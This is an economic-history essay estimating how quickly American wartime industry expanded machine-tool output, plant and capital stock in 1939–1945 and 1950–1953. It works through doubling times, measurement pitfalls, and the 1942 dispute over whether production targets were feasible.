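# How fast wartime economies expanded industrial capacity, and what that implies for a sudden economic transition

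## What counts as expanding industrial capacity, and how its speed is measured

Industrial mobilisation means turning a country's industry to supplying a war. Several large economies did this within a few years in the twentieth century, and their records are the main historical evidence on how quickly an economy could make more machines if demand for them suddenly became almost unlimited. Economic historians first studied these cases to understand the wars, but people concerned with other abrupt changes, such as climate policy or the growth of robot production, have since used the same figures.

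War comes closest to such a test because it removes a common reason for slow expansion, which is doubt that there will be buyers when the factory opens. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, describes how the American government removed that risk. It signed cost-plus contracts, which covered a firm's costs and added a profit, and it let firms write off war investments quickly. From the summer of 1941 it also limited, and later banned, the production of cars, refrigerators and many other consumer durables. War also makes it easier to separate cause from effect. In peacetime, cheaper goods sell in larger numbers and larger production runs make goods cheaper, so it is hard to tell which came first. Armies order tanks because they are fighting, regardless of changes in price, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, treat the Second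 World War as a natural experiment.

The comparison has limits. Rockoff points out that the large American projects he describes relied on a political consensus that is rare in peacetime, and that all of them except the atomic bomb used known technologies. A wartime government also wants weapons by a certain date, so it places little value on a factory that would open after the fighting, however much that factory might add to the economy ten years later.

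### Capital, capacity and conversion

Capital goods are goods that firms use to produce other goods, such as machine tools, factories, power stations and merchant ships. The capital stock is all the capital goods in use at a given time. It can shrink even while an economy builds new capital goods, if the old ones wear out faster. Kuznets (1944), in *National Product, War and Prewar*, therefore separates gross additions, which count all new equipment and construction, from net additions, which subtract the wear. Kuznets (1945), in *National Product, 1939-1943*, gives fuller estimates. Outside the government's war programme, gross additions to American capital came to $2.7 billion in 1943, but the stock shrank by $6.5 billion.

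Munitions are all finished war goods, including aircraft, ships, tanks, guns and ammunition. A tank is not a capital good because it produces nothing, but the lathe that cut its gears is. *Guns and Ice Cream*, a blog post on the war economy, quotes a writer who misses this distinction and calls tanks and warplanes capital goods with service lives of a few hours. The post replies that much of the wartime investment in plant soon moved to civilian use. Kuznets wanted to count finished weapons separately from the plants that made them, but had to combine them because of the statistics available.

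Capacity is the most that a plant or industry can produce with its installed capital under a stated working schedule. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines it as the highest output a plant can sustain on a realistic schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming enough inputs to operate the capital in place. The Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)* describes a survey in which American factories report two ceilings, one for full production and one for production in a national emergency. Suppose a plant makes 60 engines a week but could make 80 on its ordinary full schedule and 120 in an emergency. It is running at 75 per cent of its full-production capacity and 50 per cent of its emergency capacity, and could double its output without buying new machines.

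Utilisation is how intensively firms use installed capital, in hours and shifts. The Federal Reserve calculates it as output divided by capacity, so an output index of 100 at 80 per cent utilisation implies a capacity index of 125. Conversion means switching an existing plant and its workforce from civilian to war products. Workers replace the production lines, but the building, managers and staff are already in place. Rockoff argues that a busy factory may therefore turn to war work sooner than a closed one can reopen, so long as the government carries the risk. American car makers said much the same before Pearl Harbor, when they were resisting pressure to begin limited weapons production. Rockoff finds their argument self-serving but reasonable.

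### Where a large multiple comes from

These terms fit together in an accounting identity:

output of war goods = capital stock × share of it used for war goods × utilisation × output per unit of capital used

The last term is output per unit of capital per hour of operation, which avoids counting longer hours twice. Because the terms multiply, moderate changes in several of them can change the result enormously.

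Suppose that over the first few years of a war, a country adds 30 per cent to its capital stock, raises the share of that stock making war goods from 5 to 50 per cent, runs its machines for 50 per cent more hours, and gets 20 per cent more output from each machine-hour. Its output of war goods rises by a factor of 1.3 × 10 × 1.5 × 1.2, or about 23. Without the new capital, it would still have risen 18-fold. Growth in war output can therefore greatly overstate how fast a country adds factories and machines.

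American figures show a similar pattern, although they record the war's share of national product rather than of capital. Kuznets estimated the resources that went into each part of the economy, valued at 1939 prices. On his estimates, gross national product grew about 50 per cent between 1939 and 1943, while the war share rose from 1.8 to 42 per cent. Together these imply that war output rose about 35-fold, with the shift in share alone accounting for a factor of 23. Most of the war effort still drew on resources that had not been in use in 1939, rather than on what civilians gave up, since annual war output rose by $48.8 billion and annual total product by $40 billion. When war production starts from almost nothing, an economy that grows by half and devotes the whole increase to the war will record a very large multiple.

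Some of the terms have upper limits. A share that starts at 5 per cent can rise at most 20-fold. A factory on a 40-hour week can run for at most 168 hours, a little over four times as long, and would need to stop for repairs well before that. An economy can make these gains only once. Growth in the capital stock is different because new machines can be used to make more machines, so this growth bears most directly on how long rapid expansion could continue.

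The identity is exact, but its terms are hard to separate in practice. Converting a plant usually takes some new equipment, which raises the capital stock and the war share together. New machines may also be better, which would raise output per unit of capital. Output per unit of capital also depends on demand. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki studied American aircraft production lines in the Second World War and found that government orders raised productivity, with the gains concentrated in plants where capacity was tightest.

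### Doubling times

Wartime series cover different spans, so comparing them requires a common unit. The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual multiplier)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A product whose output quadruples in 18 months has an annual multiplier of 4 to the power 12/18, or about 2.52, and the formula gives nine months. That is easy to check, since quadrupling is two doublings. A capital stock that grows 50 per cent in four years has an annual multiplier of about 1.107. Its doubling time is 82 months, or roughly 6.8 years.

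If the invented country's expansion took four years, its output of war goods doubled every ten and a half months, while its capital stock was growing at a rate that would double it in ten and a half years. A forecaster who used the doubling time for war goods as the doubling time for an industrial economy would be wrong by a factor of twelve.

### How wartime figures mislead

A very small starting base inflates growth rates. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) reports that between 1939 and 1944 American gross national product rose 52 per cent and industrial output tripled, while munitions went from "virtually nothing" to unprecedented levels. Materials show the same pattern, with Rockoff reporting wartime multiples of 1.8 for steel, 6.9 for aluminium and 72 for magnesium. Steel had the smallest multiple, but the industry was already so large that this meant roughly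 40 million extra tons a year.

The year with the highest growth multiple may not be the year with the largest increase. Kuznets puts American war output, at 1939 resource prices, at $1.4 billion in 1939, $2.5 billion in 1940, $9.9 billion in 1941, $34.3 billion in 1942 and $50.2 billion in 1943. The highest annual multiple was about 4, in 1941, when output rose by $7.4 billion. In 1942 the multiple fell to about 3.5, but output rose by $24.4 billion. Had output kept quadrupling after 1941, it would have reached about $155 billion in 1943, when the economy's whole gross product was $119 billion.

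Correcting for the base can go wrong too. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, from the same study by Gropman, denies that there was any production miracle and offers a peacetime comparison: industrial production rose 53 per cent from 1921 to 1925, against 25 per cent from 1941 to 1945. But 1921 was itself a year of deep depression, as Kuznets notes of comparisons that begin there, and 1945 was the year in which war orders stopped. Gropman is right that munitions output started from a depressed level, but his comparison gives peacetime the same advantage. (How much American plant and labour stood idle in 1940 is a dispute of its own.)

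Counting units misleads when the product changes. *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces, gives several measures of the growth in military aircraft production between 1940 and 1944. The doubling times below come from applying the formula to the chapter's totals.

| Measure | 1940 | 1944 | Multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | about 6,000 | over 96,000 | 16 | 12 months |
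| Engine horsepower | 16 million | 431 million | 27 | 10 months |
| Value of output | $552 million | $16.7 billion | 30 | 10 months |
| Aircraft weight | 24.6 million lb | 1,101 million lb | 45 | 9 months |

Much of the gap between 16 and 45 arose because planes were generally far larger and more complex by 1944. Average engine power rose from about 1,000 to nearly 1,700 horsepower. Weight is the better measure of how much manufacturing took place, but it does not capture improvements such as a better gunsight or radio. Kuznets thought that the warplanes of 1939–40 and 1942–43 resembled each other "more in name than in substance".

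The choice of unit also affects conclusions about capital. *The Production Record* estimates that floor space for aircraft work grew perhaps twelvefold, though the figure is rough because there were many subcontractors. Output per square foot nearly quadrupled when measured by weight but rose by only a third when measured in planes. Floor space is a crude proxy for capital, and some of its growth came from subcontracting, since the main contractors' own space grew eight or nine times.

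Prices cause the most trouble in measurements of a whole economy, because bombers and barracks cannot be added together in physical units such as pounds or horsepower. In current prices, American gross national product rose from $79.4 billion in 1939 to $178.1 billion in 1943, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 years. Part of that increase was inflation, but removing it requires 1939 prices for war goods, many of which did not exist that year. The US Department of Commerce assumed that munitions prices had not changed and calculated real growth of 75 per cent. Under the same assumption, but with Kuznets's definition of national product, growth was 87 per cent.

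Kuznets estimated how prices had changed for the labour, capital and government services that went into war goods, and used those estimates to work out the quantity of resources involved. He then had to decide how much output the resources had produced. He preferred to assume that war industries in the first half of 1943 were still about 20 per cent less efficient than comparable industries had been in 1939, because they had grown in haste and under constant design changes. On that assumption, national product rose 49 per cent in four years, a doubling time of seven years. He admitted that the choice was "largely a matter of judgment", and assuming high efficiency in the war plants raises the figure to 74 per cent.

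The disagreement affects estimates of how much of the war effort came from expansion and how much from reallocation. In Kuznets's preferred estimates, growth in national product between 1941 and 1943 equalled about half of the increase in war output or somewhat less, and the rest came from cuts elsewhere, nearly all in civilian investment. In the Department of Commerce's figures, growth equalled more than 70 per cent of the increase, or well over 90 per cent in current prices.

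## American machine tools, 1939–1945 and 1950–1953

Machine tools cut or press metal into parts for almost every kind of machine, including other machine tools. Machine tool production is therefore the most direct wartime evidence on how fast an economy can add to its own means of production. The American machine tool industry was very small. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (Senate Select Committee on Small Business, 1952) counted about 300 firms, typically with 200 to 250 workers each, and put their combined sales in a normal year at about $300 million, which one large car maker could match in a month.

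Demand also fluctuated sharply. The value of shipments fell 87 per cent between 1929 and 1932, according to FRED's *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States*. Output was still only about $145 million in 1938, according to a period article reposted as *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013). Foreign orders drove much of the early recovery. Exports normally took 20 to 25 per cent of output, but early in 1940 *Time* reported a best guess that they were taking close to half, as European aircraft plants and arsenals bought American tools.

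### Three doublings in three years

Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* puts machine tool deliveries at $200 million in 1939. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives figures for 1940 and 1941 from the National Machine Tool Builders' Association. The 1942 total comes from testimony to the Senate committee.

| Year | Output | Multiple of previous year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million | – | – |
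| 1940 | $450 million | 2.25 | 10 months |
| 1941 | $775 million | 1.7 | 15 months |
| 1942 | $1,540 million | 2.0 | 12 months |

Output rose 7.7-fold over the three years, doubling about every 12 months. The doubling times for individual years are less certain because the counts differ. Time also reported $840 million for 1941, which would make the last two 13 and 14 months.

Growth in machine tool output slowed in 1942, though the yearly totals don't show it. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, builders were already delivering $100 million of tools a month. They averaged $128 million a month in 1942, only 28 per cent more, so most of the apparent doubling in 1942 had taken place before the year began. A lack of orders did not cause the slowdown. The War Production Board, which directed the war economy, had asked for $166 million a month, and builders fell nearly a quarter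 short.

All these values are in current prices, so part of the growth may be inflation. Machine counts provide a check. Warner & Swasey, a large maker of lathes, told the Senate committee that its output had risen from 80 machines a month in 1939 to 300 in the middle of 1941, a factor of 3.75. The value of the whole industry's output rose by a factor of 3.9 to 4.2 from 1939 to 1941. This is only one firm, but the comparison suggests that higher prices explain little of the early growth. If prices had risen by 25 per cent between 1939 and 1942, correcting for this would lengthen the doubling time only from 12 months to 14.

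Some contemporary claims were much larger. In December 1942 the War Production Board announced that output was fifteen times the 1939 level, according to *Machine Tools* (1942), a report in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age. The Board also reported unfilled orders of over a billion dollars, or nine months' work. That implies production of somewhat more than $110 million a month, about seven times the 1939 average, so the Board must have used a different base, perhaps a slack month.

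### How builders expanded

Between 1939 and 1941 the industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000, by Time's count, while deliveries rose 4.2-fold. Deliveries per worker therefore rose by more than 60 per cent, partly because of longer hours. American Machinist's *1940s* (2000), a history by the industry's trade magazine, names the Monarch Machine Tool Company as the first American firm to run two shifts to meet wartime needs. Early in 1942, builders were trying to add a third and fourth shift but had too few skilled workers. Time's *Kokomo's Count* describes foremen and supervisors working 70 hours a week to keep plants going.

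Firms from other industries also began to make machine tools. The Office of Production Management, the War Production Board's predecessor, encouraged them to copy well-known designs instead of developing their own. *1941 mechanical engineering* mentions a General Motors plant that built planers, which machine large flat surfaces, from an established builder's patterns and drawings. Former makers of printing presses and hoists built other types. Kingsbury, which made both toys and machine tools, stopped making toys. This outside help was useful, but the specialist builders must have made most of the wartime tools themselves. Subcontractors supplied a little over 20 per cent of output in 1952, and the Senate committee heard that this was a larger share than at the 1942 peak.

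Some builders also added factory space. Giddings & Lewis, for example, considerably enlarged its main factory in Wisconsin at the government's request, according to American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change*.

A machine tool builder that expanded took a serious risk, because it had to hire workers and buy materials months before it could deliver a machine, and the eventual user might not yet have a war contract. Pool orders moved that risk to the government. An agency ordered a batch of standard machines before it knew who would need them. War contractors could then buy the machines as their own orders came through, and the government was responsible for any left unsold. The government used pool orders in the Second World War and again after 1950, when they exceeded a billion dollars.

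Factories could also do without some new tools. A second reposted article, *1942 mechanical engineering* (2013), argues that good mechanics adapted existing machines to jobs they weren't designed for, while others waited for special equipment. It adds that some firms ordered new machines because they would be valuable after the war. Firms therefore probably ordered more new tools than war production required.

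Deciding who should get the tools was also difficult. Mason Britton, a former publisher of American Machinist, worked out the wartime system of priorities. He found that officials wanted new plants but generally did not realise the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

### Why output peaked before munitions

Demand for machine tools depends mainly on how fast other industries are growing. Suppose aircraft factories have 100,000 tools, each of which lasts 20 years. (American tax guidelines gave a milling machine 20 years and a turret lathe 25.) To double their capacity within a year, the factories need 100,000 additional tools and about 5,000 replacements. The next year, they need only about 10,000 replacements to hold production at that level. Orders for tools fall by 90 per cent even though aircraft output is at a record.

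War made this effect stronger, because a tool had to arrive early enough for its products to reach the fighting. In 1942, Time magazine traced the weapons then in use to plants that opened in 1941 with tools ordered late in 1940. On the same timetable, tools made in 1942 would produce weapons that reached the fighting in late 1943 or 1944.

The last big government order for the aviation industry came in November 1942, according to American Machinist's *Machining for freedom*. Munitions output kept rising until it peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, according to Gropman. Tool builders did not all slow down at once, because they still had old orders to fill. Warner & Swasey's output peaked at 750 machines a month in mid-1943.

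Comparable yearly values for 1943 to 1945 are harder to find, but the number of machines shipped gives a rough measure of the fall. The industry shipped about 300,000 in 1942, and American Machinist puts the wartime total at about 800,000. Even if that total covers only 1942 to 1945, shipments averaged fewer than 170,000 a year in the three years after the peak.

Because output peaked early, this episode provides limited evidence about sustained growth. Output fell after 1942 because the government had ordered most of the tools it wanted, so the fall does not show that builders had reached a physical limit. But growth had already slowed sharply during 1942, when builders had more orders than they could fill. The record therefore supports a doubling time of about a year, but only for roughly three doublings and in a tiny industry that could draw workers and materials from a much larger economy.

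### How much the stock of tools grew

The number of tools in use grew much more slowly than yearly output. American Machinist reports that more machine tools were made from 1940 to 1943 than in the previous forty years. If this refers to the number of tools, and nearly all the new ones stayed in American factories, the stock would have at least doubled in four years. That is optimistic, since many tools went abroad and others wore out or replaced older ones.

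The magazine's 1963 inventory of American metalworking equipment allows a more cautious estimate. It counted 3,353,000 cutting and forming machines, according to a document from UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. The country presumably had fewer in 1940, so the 800,000 wartime tools were equal to at least 24 per cent of the 1940 stock, before subtracting exports and scrap.

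Growth of 24 per cent over five years implies a doubling time of about 16 years, while the optimistic reading implies four. The true figure probably lies between them, but even four years is four times the doubling time for annual output.

### The Korean War shortage

When the war ended, about 300,000 surplus tools came on to the market. The government sold them at 15 cents on the dollar, according to Time's *The Key to Rearmament*, and schools often paid far less. The Senate committee investigated the Des Moines University of Lawsonomy, which had bought 62 tools for $4,480 and reportedly resold 45 of them for more than $120,000. With so many cheap machines available, builders had few customers for new ones. In July 1950, a month after the Korean War began, the industry shipped just over $25 million of tools.

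Shipments reached about $86 million in January 1952, having doubled every ten months for a year and a half. Officials expected $115 million a month by July 1952. In value, shipments grew at least as fast as they had after 1939, but they started from a depressed level, and the rearmament programme needed tools much sooner than builders could make them. In July 1951 the industry had a 23-month backlog. *Time* attributed the delay partly to builders having to make tools for their own plants before they could make more for anyone else.

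They also blamed the federal government. Industry representatives had asked for help in September 1950, but most of it came only after a government directive in July 1951. Because a tool took 6 to 12 months to build, a price freeze in January 1951 had held many machines at prices agreed before the war. The builders also had no priority for scarce materials. From August 1951 the government raised the price ceilings and gave the builders first priority for new tools. By the end of the year it had also given them the same access to materials as military programmes.

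Swan Bergstrom, who ran the government's machine-tool programme, called the directive the turning point and told the Senate committee that output had nearly doubled in the six months after it. He measured from July, when shipments were lower than in either June or August. The committee's monthly figures show a doubling time of about 7 months between January and June 1951, and 11 months between June and December. Growth did not speed up after the directive, though government help may well have kept the expansion going. Some of the later increase may reflect the higher price ceilings.

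Training was a more persistent obstacle. Warner & Swasey had 600 production workers in June 1950 and hired nearly 1,000 people in the next six months, too many for the experienced staff to teach. Efficiency fell by about 37%. If all the new workers went into production and stayed, a workforce 2.7 times as large could do only about 1.7 times as much work. Keeping workers was also difficult. Bullard, another large builder, hired 2,871 people between January 1951 and February 1952, while 1,473 left.

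The shortage did more damage because nobody had decided which weapons should come first. The armed services did not agree on a list of priorities until January 1952, and two officials testified that they had tossed a coin to settle part of the order. Without a list, tools went to many programmes at once, and few programmes had the full set they needed to start production. Westinghouse had received 2,000 of the 3,800 tools for a new jet engine by March 1952, but could not start production because it lacked 400 critical ones. Bergstrom thought that if the services had agreed on a list a year earlier, the same supply of tools would have produced many more finished weapons.

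Converting a car maker to machine-tool production could be expensive. In January 1951 the Air Force wanted more of Bullard's large vertical lathes, so officials proposed that Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, build 757 of them. Negotiations lasted until September. By February 1952, about half a year later, Fisher was within weeks of delivering its first lathe. But each machine would have cost about $90,600, compared with about $38,000 for one from Bullard's own plant. The government cancelled the order after the Air Force found that it no longer needed the lathes.

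Bergstrom claimed that output in the summer of 1952 would compare well with the 1942 peak, even after adjusting for prices. The comparison is less favourable when output is measured by the number of machines. Early in 1952 Warner & Swasey was making 213 a month and Bullard 75 to 80, both less than 30 per cent of their wartime maximums. But newer machines took more work to build. Bullard's wartime vertical lathe had slightly over 300 parts, while its successor had about 850.

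As a result, arms makers expanded production more slowly than the armed services had planned. The military asked Pratt & Whitney to double its production of aircraft engines in 9 months and treble it in 15. Doubling took 15 months, and the company expected trebling to take 24. The Air Force reduced its overall requirement from 2,400 engines a month to 800, at first mainly because the original schedules were unachievable and later to save money. These cuts reduced demand for machine tools. In March 1952, for the first time since the Korean War began, tool builders delivered more than customers ordered, and by May the backlog had fallen to less than 14 months of work.

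## New American war plants and the limits of the whole economy, 1940–1945

American spending on factory construction roughly doubled each year from 1940 to 1942, a pace similar to that of machine tool output. Gropman's *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) puts it at about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. After the third quarter of 1942, it fell for the rest of the war. Rockoff quotes an estimate by the economist Robert J. Gordon that public and private spending on manufacturing buildings and equipment totaled about $29 billion over the war.

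The federal government paid for more than half of this. Its agencies spent $17.2 billion on industrial facilities between July 1940 and June 1945, roughly nine-tenths of it in manufacturing. More than $9 billion came from the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The subsidiary paid for and owned each plant, and a private company ran it, usually with an option to buy it after the war. Jesse Jones, who oversaw the parent agency, estimated that by 1945 these investments made up 71 per cent of the country's capacity for building aircraft and their engines.

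Public ownership, like the pool orders for machine tools, moved the risk of expansion to the government. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) gives the example of Alcoa, the aluminium producer, which critics accused of expanding too slowly before the war. Once the Defense Plant Corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

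The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a think tank, argues that taxes and subsidies work too slowly when an economy has to change quickly, so the government must direct credit or spend the money itself. Landon-Lane and Rockoff are more sceptical of planning. They compare 1942 to the California gold rush, with firms chasing profits and workers chasing high wages, but they also think the boom depended on the government's willingness to pay for it.

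### How much the capital stock grew

The US Department of Commerce later estimated the nonfarm business capital stock after subtracting depreciation. The estimate includes plants that the government owned and private firms operated. The table compares this stock with the War Production Board's munitions series, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce.

| Year | Munitions output (1943 prices) | Multiple of previous year | Private capital (1958 prices) | Government-owned plant (1958 prices) | Total capital (1958 prices) |
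|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $2.8 billion | – | $192.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $192.8 billion |
| 1941 | $8.5 billion | 3.0 | $195.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $201.8 billion |
| 1942 | $31.6 billion | 3.7 | $190.1 billion | $21.0 billion | $211.1 billion |
| 1943 | $56.4 billion | 1.8 | $182.4 billion | $36.7 billion | $219.1 billion |
| 1944 | $61.3 billion | 1.1 | $178.9 billion | $44.8 billion | $223.7 billion |
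| 1945 | – | – | $181.8 billion | $50.2 billion | $232.0 billion |

Munitions output rose 22-fold in four years, doubling about every 11 months on average. It was doubling every six months in 1942 and every 14 months in 1943, but at the 1944 rate doubling would have taken more than eight years. The capital stock grew 20 per cent in five years, a rate that would double it in about 19 years. Government plants accounted for all of that growth, since private capital shrank. The 20 per cent figure may be too high, because double and triple shifts wore machinery out faster than usual, as the economist Robert Higgs pointed out (cited in Field 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*).

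These totals include shops, railways and power companies, which received little of the new investment, so manufacturing capital must have grown faster. Field estimates that it grew 3.9 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948, a doubling time of 18 years, but this estimate covers only private assets and includes three years of peace.

R. Elberton Smith, who wrote the Army's official history of the mobilisation, found that the expansion of war plants in the three years to the end of 1943 equalled half of all investment in manufacturing over the previous two decades. If factories and their equipment lasted 20 years on average, those two decades of investment made up the whole stock when the expansion began. War plants then increased that stock by 50 per cent in three years, which implies a doubling time of about five years. This rough estimate is somewhat optimistic, because many buildings last longer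 than 20 years and the calculation ignores wear.

The second calculation starts from the Commerce Department's figures. Because manufacturing earned a little under 28 per cent of national income in 1940, the calculation assumes that it held 20 to 30 per cent of business capital. It also assumes that manufacturing received nine-tenths of the new government plant and that its private capital stayed level. Under these assumptions, manufacturing's total capital stock would have grown by 77 to 115 per cent in five years, doubling every four and a half to six years.

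A doubling time of five or six years is therefore a reasonable estimate for American manufacturing capital during the war, about six times the doubling time for munitions. At that rate the capital stock would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 between 1940 and 1944, and conversion, longer hours and greater efficiency would have to explain the remaining factor of 13 in munitions output. The new plants mattered more than the factor of 1.7 suggests, because the government concentrated them in war industries. Gropman thinks conversion alone could not have supplied all the munitions the country needed.

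Employment figures show how large the effect of conversion was. By Landon-Lane and Rockoff's count, the industries that made munitions already had 4.4 million workers in September 1940, when munitions output was tiny, so most of these workers must have been making civilian goods. Three years later the same industries had 10.2 million workers, 2.3 times as many, but munitions output per worker had risen nearly eightfold. Much of the rise in output per worker came from workers switching products, so it is a poor measure of how much more efficiently they worked.

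### The slack of 1940 and when it ran out

The American economy had not fully recovered from the Depression when rearmament began. Gropman counts 8.1 million unemployed in 1940, and Field puts the rate at close to 15 per cent. Gropman finds that five million were still out of work at the end of 1941. By 1944 the number had fallen to 670,000.

Rockoff thinks people exaggerate the importance of this slack. Official statistics at the time counted workers on federal relief projects as unemployed. Rockoff finds that 11.3 per cent of the civilian labour force had no job in 1939, and another 5.9 per cent worked on relief projects. Excluding relief workers, unemployment averaged 6 per cent in 1941, about the level of an American recession in the 1950s. The distinction matters less for capacity, since many relief workers were able and willing to move into war production. Either way, a large part of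 the slack had gone before Pearl Harbor.

Factories had unused hours as well as unused space. The War Production Board estimated that by the spring of 1943 the metal-products industries were using their facilities nearly twice as intensively as before the war. It judged that this more intensive use contributed nearly as much to the wartime rise in industrial output as all the new facilities did, and thought it had mattered most in 1940 and 1941. By late 1944, intensity of use had fallen to about two-thirds above the pre-war level.

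Materials reached a limit sooner. Output of basic industrial materials rose by about a third between 1939 and 1941, then hardly at all in 1942, even as munitions output nearly quadrupled. Output of some materials, such as aluminium, kept growing rapidly, but for most others the war industries had to take supplies that had previously gone to civilians.

The slack in labour lasted longer. Total hours worked in the United States rose steadily through 1940 and 1941 and peaked in the summer of 1943, according to Rockoff. Manufacturing employment rose by 6.4 million, or 63 per cent, between 1939 and 1944. Gropman attributes most of the growth in employment to the unemployed and to women entering work.

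Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested whether the supply of unemployed workers affected how fast production expanded. They compared monthly growth in munitions output, from January 1942 to its peak, with the number of people unemployed a month earlier. When three million people are unemployed, their equation predicts growth of about 11 per cent a month, which would double output in six and a half months. When one million are unemployed, it predicts 2 per cent, and doubling would take nearly three years. The equation explains only about a third of the variation, and it cannot cleanly separate the effect of labour from that of time, because the military was also beginning to cut its orders in late 1943. But the result is consistent with the other evidence that the fastest growth depended on idle resources.

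Once these resources were in use, war production competed directly with other investment. The government could build war plants quickly partly because the country was building so little else. According to Field, housing starts fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944. Growth in public infrastructure such as roads, bridges and waterworks slowed from 4.2 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941 to 0.15 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948.

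### The feasibility dispute of 1942

On 6 January 1942 President Roosevelt announced production targets for aircraft, ships and anti-aircraft guns, including 60,000 planes that year and 125,000 in 1943. Over the next few months the new War Production Board agreed that the Army and Navy could place orders without its prior approval. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the Board had much choice, since it had too few staff to examine so many contracts. The military could now order more than the economy could make, and no agency was in a good position to stop it.

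The system for ranking orders made this worse. Officials could rate an order from A-1 downwards, and factories had to complete the highest-rated orders first. No official wanted the blame for a late project, so officials gave A-1 ratings to so many orders that the rating became little more than permission to search for materials. The government divided A-1 into ten grades and later added ratings above it, but did not reduce the total number of orders.

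Simon Kuznets was then working for the Board's planning committee, chaired by another economist, Robert Nathan. In March 1942 Kuznets wrote a memorandum that may have been the first to identify what officials later called the feasibility problem. He and Nathan concluded that the combined programmes required more than the economy could produce.

Later estimates by the economist John Kendrick, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, show how such a limit arises. At 1943 prices, American gross domestic product was $155 billion in 1941. National security took $14 billion of that, leaving $141 billion for everything else. By 1943 gross domestic product had risen to $191 billion. A war programme of $100 billion would have left $91 billion for other uses, a cut of more than a third in two years. Actual war spending was $80 billion, so other uses fell by 22 per cent.

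An impossible programme also does more harm than a late one, because when the government orders too much of everything, some factories take materials for parts that nobody can assemble. Two officers warned the Army-Navy Munitions Board in March 1942 that the country would have "guns without gun sights" and plants idle for lack of equipment. The same kind of imbalance delayed Westinghouse's jet engines in 1952.

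The military objected strongly to the economists' calculation. In September 1942 General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, rejected their evidence and judgement and recommended hiding the report. A more reasonable argument for high targets was that they would push factories to produce as much as possible. The War Production Board seems to have taken this approach in 1943, when it allotted more carbon steel than it expected the mills to make.

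Shortages had already forced some cuts by then. In July 1942 the government reduced its shipbuilding programme because it lacked steel plate, valves and engines. The main reduction came in November, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, cut the overall war programme for 1943 from about $93 billion to about $80 billion.

That month the Board also announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency told the Board how much it needed, received an allotment, and divided it among its contractors. An agency that received less steel would have to cut its programme, which would also reduce its demand for labour and other materials. In the last quarter of 1943 agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel against an expected supply of 15.4 million, and the Board allotted them about 85 per cent of their request.

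Munitions output rose 78 per cent in 1943. Several broader measures of war output in Landon-Lane and Rockoff's table, including Kendrick's, are about $80 billion for the year. These measures differ in coverage, so their close match with the revised programme may be partly luck. Aircraft production never reached Roosevelt's target for 1943, even in 1944, when the country built 96,318 planes. The results support Kuznets and Nathan, but not conclusively, because the services had by then stopped asking for the full amount.

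Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to deserve much of the credit some historians give it for the growth in 1943. The plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output was already at 86 per cent of its wartime peak and the shortages it was meant to solve were easing. Agencies did not pass on all their steel allotments to contractors, who did not use all they received. Copper production peaked in June, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then fell because orders fell.

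The monthly figures also show that growth was closer to a straight line than to steady doubling. In Landon-Lane and Rockoff's analysis, output began to climb nearly seven times as steeply in January 1942 and kept up a similar pace until December 1943. Adding roughly the same amount each month produces very short doubling times at first and much longer ones later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the initial delay to the time it took to build plants and train workers. Factory construction peaked in the third quarter of 1942, and munitions output levelled off a little over a year later.

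Munitions output levelled off partly because the armed forces no longer needed it to grow at the earlier rate, even though the country might have been able to produce more. Monthly output had stayed above $5 billion since the summer of 1943. The War Production Board reported in *War Production in 1944* (1945) that it had largely solved the problems of materials and facilities, and that it sometimes faced surpluses. Labour was the only resource still in short supply, mostly for particular skills and places.

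### Whether there was a production miracle

Gropman argues against a production miracle by comparing industrial growth of 53 per cent in 1921–25 with 25 per cent in 1941–45. His figures for periods ending a year earlier reverse the result, with production rising 38 per cent from 1921 to 1924 and 45 per cent from 1941 to 1944.

On a yearly basis, the peacetime rate is about 11 per cent with either end date, but the wartime rate rises from 5.7 to 13.2 per cent when 1945 is left out. Gropman's more striking comparison therefore depends almost entirely on including 1945.

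Starting the wartime comparison in 1939 would also be fairer, since 1939, like 1921, was a depressed year. Gropman reports that industrial production grew 15 per cent a year and doubled between 1939 and 1945. (He also writes in the same study that it tripled by 1944, but at 15 per cent a year it would only have doubled by then.) Growth of 15 per cent a year was faster than the recovery of the early 1920s, but not many times faster.

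His broader argument still holds after these corrections. At 13 to 15 per cent a year, industrial production would double in five to six years, about the same doubling time as estimated for manufacturing capital. The extraordinary growth was in munitions, and Gropman attributes it to the conversion of existing industry and government money for new plants. Both could have increased munitions output this much without American industry as a whole growing at an unprecedented rate.

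### Whether the gains lasted

Robert Gordon argues that wartime expansion still had a lasting effect because it taught manufacturers to produce more with the same resources. He writes that companies learned to make ships and aircraft with far less labour, and that "people do not forget". Since nearly every branch of manufacturing had helped to make military equipment, he expects these lessons to have spread widely after the war. He estimates that economy-wide productivity grew by about 3.4 per cent a year in the 1940s, compared with 1.8 per cent in the 1930s.

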